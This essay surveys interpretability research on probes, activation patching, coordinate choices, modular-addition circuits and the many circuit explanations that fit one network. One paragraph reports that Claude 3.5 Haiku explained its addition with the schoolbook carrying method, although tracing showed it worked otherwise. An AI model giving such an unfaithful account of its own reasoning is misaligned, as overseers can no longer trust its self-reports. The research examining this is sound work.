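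*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes could read speed, momentum and the strength of gravity in networks that generate video. No single frame shows how strong gravity is, and probes on the networks' inputs recovered little about it, so the networks must have worked it out by combining frames. Adding a probe's direction back into the activations could reverse the way a ball rolled. This shows that the networks use something related to the direction of motion, but it does not show the same for gravity or force. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the most readable layers were not the ones where disturbances changed the video most, so the layers that are easiest to read are not necessarily the most influential.

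Force is harder to find when it doesn't follow from the visible motion. A fridge door and a cabinet door can swing along similar paths but need different amounts of force. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) applied a simple probe to each of 13 models, using real videos with measured forces. Most models' activations showed when contact occurred but not how strong the force was. No model accounted for more than 17 per cent of the variation in force during contact, and on one of the two data sets most models did worse than always guessing the average. Fine-tuning one model on measured forces made it better at following changes in force, including on the data set it had not trained on, so the videos contain some usable information about force.

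## If every internal value can be read and changed, is the question settled?

Researchers can read and change every number in an orbit-predicting network, but they still disagree about whether it computes forces. Neuroscientists often blame such disagreements on a lack of data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that idea on a microprocessor, for which they had complete data.

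### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to whole programs. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to it to see whether they would reveal what engineers already knew.

In one test they disabled the transistors one at a time, and some of these lesions stopped only one of the games. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two binary digits, that many programs could need. Researchers who saw the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that they had found cells specific to Donkey Kong. In another test, the activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct connection with brightness. The methods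 found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip organises its processing.

A processor is not a brain, and three games are a very small sample of behaviour. With a hundred programs, the supposed Donkey Kong transistors would probably have mattered for many of them. Lesions may therefore still be useful, but the study shows that researchers can have complete data and still not know which experiments to do or what the parts they find are for.

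### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is also a trained model, so some of its success may come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Then they randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, because the researchers invented them after it was trained, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

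| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes did almost equally well on real parts of speech, but the more complex one could memorise nearly anything. Its success is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) but more selective (31.4) than on the first.

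Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

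Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that uses a language model's activations to classify statements as true or false. The researchers split the activations into recurring patterns, called features, and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe mainly disturbed the probe's reading and changed 6 per cent of the answers, while removing random features changed 1 per cent.

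### When a change creates the effect

Activation patching is the usual way to test whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on one input, save some of its activations, and copy them into a run on another input. If the output changes as though the second input had some property of the first, they conclude that those activations carry the property and that the network uses them.

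Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it equals x. In normal use, only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first is multiplied by zero and the second is always zero.

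Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches in values from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But the researcher could instead patch the direction that mixes the first two units equally. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each of them. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The patch activates the second unit, which no ordinary input activates.

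Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". An automatic search found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent on average, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. If the layer normally carried this information, patching all of it should have reduced the preference at least as much.

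In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), developers of the search method rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that the patch had changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half is substantial when several parts of the model contribute to the same task.

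Wu and colleagues also criticise one of the tests for an illusion, which removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the effect survives. When they applied it to the third unit in the toy network, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the mixed direction, so the third unit looks like the worse candidate even though it alone produces the output. If the remaining part of each direction is scaled back up to full length, both give 5, and the test still doesn't distinguish them. This is a good objection to the test, but the second unit's value of 2 is still one that the network never produces by itself.

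It is hard to change a network's internal values without producing states that don't occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof using two activations whose natural values all lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the circle. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of intervention also push real networks away from their natural states. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it matters if the unnatural state activates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use.

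To test whether researchers could notice this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. When Liu and Chen searched for a direction that controlled the choice between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways, at least for the types that were easiest to detect. Measuring how far a patched state was from the nearest natural one did not reveal these patches. On this task, they tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

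Keeping later units within their normal ranges worked better because it blocked many of the planted pathways. But it often failed when each unit stayed in its range and only the combination was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches relied on units outside their ranges. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary experiments, although this check could have missed unnatural combinations.

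### Which coordinates does a layer use?

Makelov and colleagues note that the roles in their toy network depend on how one describes the hidden layer. Rotating the layer's axes and adjusting the weights to match would turn the mixed direction into a single unit that carries the signal.

This freedom exists in any layer whose values are used only in weighted sums. Suppose a layer holds the values (3, 1), and the next unit adds them with weights (2, −1) to get 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. If we replace the first value with the sum of the two, the layer holds (4, 1), and changing the weights to (2, −3) gives 2 × 4 − 3 × 1, which is again 5. This works for any pair of values, since 2(a + b) − 3b = 2a − b. The earlier weights can produce the new values directly, so the two networks behave identically for every input.

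Changing one unit can give different results in the two networks. Adding 1 to the second value lowers the output by 1 in the original version and by 3 in the new one. The first value in the new version is the sum, so if it stays fixed while the second value rises, the original first value has to fall. The effect of changing one value "alone" therefore depends on which other values the experimenter keeps constant. Researchers can't determine whether a network computes with speed just by looking for a speed unit, much as Robinson couldn't expect each brainstem neuron to carry only eye position.

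Nonlinear steps limit this freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces each unit's value with zero if it is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise. It turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). In the recoded layer the same state is (1, −2), which becomes (1, 0). Translating back gives (1, 0) instead of (3, 0), so this recoding no longer works. In general, the only recodings that work across a ReLU reorder the units and multiply each by a positive constant, as in converting feet to inches. Smoother functions such as GELU, which many language models use, rule out even most changes of scale.

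A transformer also has a running total, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. No function acts separately on each of its units in this way, so one can rotate it without changing the model's output if all the weights that read from it and write to it change to match. A normalisation step usually divides the values by their overall size, which a rotation preserves but a stretch in one direction changes. Some versions also subtract the average, which restricts the rotations. Softmax, another nonlinear step, turns scores into shares of attention. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73 and 27 per cent. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the shares unchanged, but doubling the scores gives 88 and 12 per cent, so their scale is not arbitrary.

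Training may also favour certain axes where the mathematics allows any axes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) mention unusually large activations that line up with single units in trained networks, which they describe as indirect evidence that individual units have a special role in storing information.

### Several ways to add

Different coordinates can describe one mechanism, but networks trained on the same task can also have different mechanisms. The best-known case is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned this kind of sum and found that it used rotations. On a clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and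 a sine, and combines them with the rule

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks often average the two points on the circle instead of rotating. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is on a line through the centre at 30 degrees, and so are the midpoints for 5 + 9 and 1 + 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 falls on this line, and each other sum has its own line, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the circle where the midpoint falls. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. Networks often compensate by running several imperfect versions in parallel.

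When Zhong and colleagues varied the width and attention strength of their networks, the networks switched abruptly between the Clock and Pizza methods. Both methods can give correct answers to every sum, but under the Pizza method, the signal for the right answer weakens as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. This doesn't happen with the Clock method, so researchers can use the signal, as well as accuracy, to tell the two methods apart.

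*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (a 2025 reply) argues that both methods carry out one more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. Each group of units in these networks similarly narrows down the possible answers, and the groups together leave only one. So whether the networks share an algorithm depends on how abstractly one describes it. The lower-level difference still matters when asking which quantities a network computes with, because only the Clock method multiplies two cosines.

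Language models also seem to use rotations for ordinary sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that three medium-sized models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles of several sizes with a straight line. On a circle that repeats every 10, the last digits of 36 and 59 are at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, the angle for 5, the last digit of 95.

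In the same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. In Quine's terms, the schoolbook rule fits the model's answers but doesn't seem to guide them. The model presumably learned to explain sums from text written by people, and learned to do them separately.

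Even networks that differ only in their random starting point can distribute the same computation differently across their units. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

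### Many explanations of one network

A single network can also have several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A circuit is a part of the network that might compute the answer by itself. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough to test every circuit. They found 85 that got every answer right with the rest of the network removed.

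Next, they tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A unit that adds the two inputs takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. It computes OR if every value above 0 counts as "true", and AND if only 2 does. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000. The researchers also started from two algorithms and looked for units that responded to patching as the algorithms' variables should. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different mappings.

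The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. A circuit that works with the rest of the network removed is sufficient, but several circuits may contribute at once in the intact network, as several brain regions help to hold the eye still. Calling the same sum OR rather than AND may also be little more than a choice of label. The 159 mappings are more troubling because each had passed an intervention test.

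Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result. An explanation of this kind needs a map that translates between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. One assumption is that each layer keeps different inputs distinct. The map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and find activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The match can therefore come from the map rather than the network, just as it came from the labels in the case of Putnam's rock.

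They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the task of predicting who receives the keys, a complicated map matched an algorithm to untrained language models, with weights still random, with 100 per cent accuracy.

### Narrowing the choice

The obvious reply is to restrict the map, for example to weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to these linear maps, and in their experiments such maps became accurate at about the stage of training when the model learned the task. Another advantage of a linear map is that the next layer can take the same kind of weighted sum. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that the architecture of these networks explains why simple readouts succeed so often.

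But networks may store some variables in ways that a linear map would miss. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can produce false matches, by combining unrelated features to imitate a variable that someone expects to find. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables, checking that the parts left out have no influence, and changing several variables at once. It says these steps reduce the problem but don't remove it.

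Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't single out one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a circuit. Larger networks may have a huge number of similar candidates. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 components out of 40, so many different sets will add up to nearly the same total. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses this to prove that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, provided the right answer scores far enough above the alternatives.

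Different circuits may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used words of different frequency to extract 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests could detect a difference, since they found one in small networks that had learned two separate rules. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives were more common when a language model was unsure of its answer.

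Predicting new cases is probably the best check on an over-complicated map. Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and it did badly, apparently because it had learned about particular names rather than how the network handles names in general. The new cases have to differ enough from the training data, though, because their maps did generalise to new sentences similar to the training ones.

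One can also accept several explanations, provided they help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions that make identical predictions. But nobody takes either version to describe parts inside a falling stone, whereas two circuit explanations differ over which units in a network produce its behaviour. An engineer repairing the network may need to know which explanation is right.

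He and colleagues ask instead which claims a limited number of interventions can settle. Their answer depends on D, the average amount of information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If the claim is true and the acceptable risk of wrongly asserting such a claim is α, confirming it takes an average of at least

ln(1/α) / D

trials. With a 5 per cent risk and a D of 0.03, that is about 100. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, they built two networks with identical outputs, one with feedback loops and one without, so experiments on those outputs could never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

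They then registered 223 claims about seven language models in advance and confirmed 220. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads, the parts that move information between words, is enough to carry the answer. Such a claim can be true even if several different sets would do. Confirming it doesn't show what the activations in those heads stand for. Researchers could similarly confirm that a few units in a network that predicts orbits carry whatever determines the next position, and still not know whether to call it a force.
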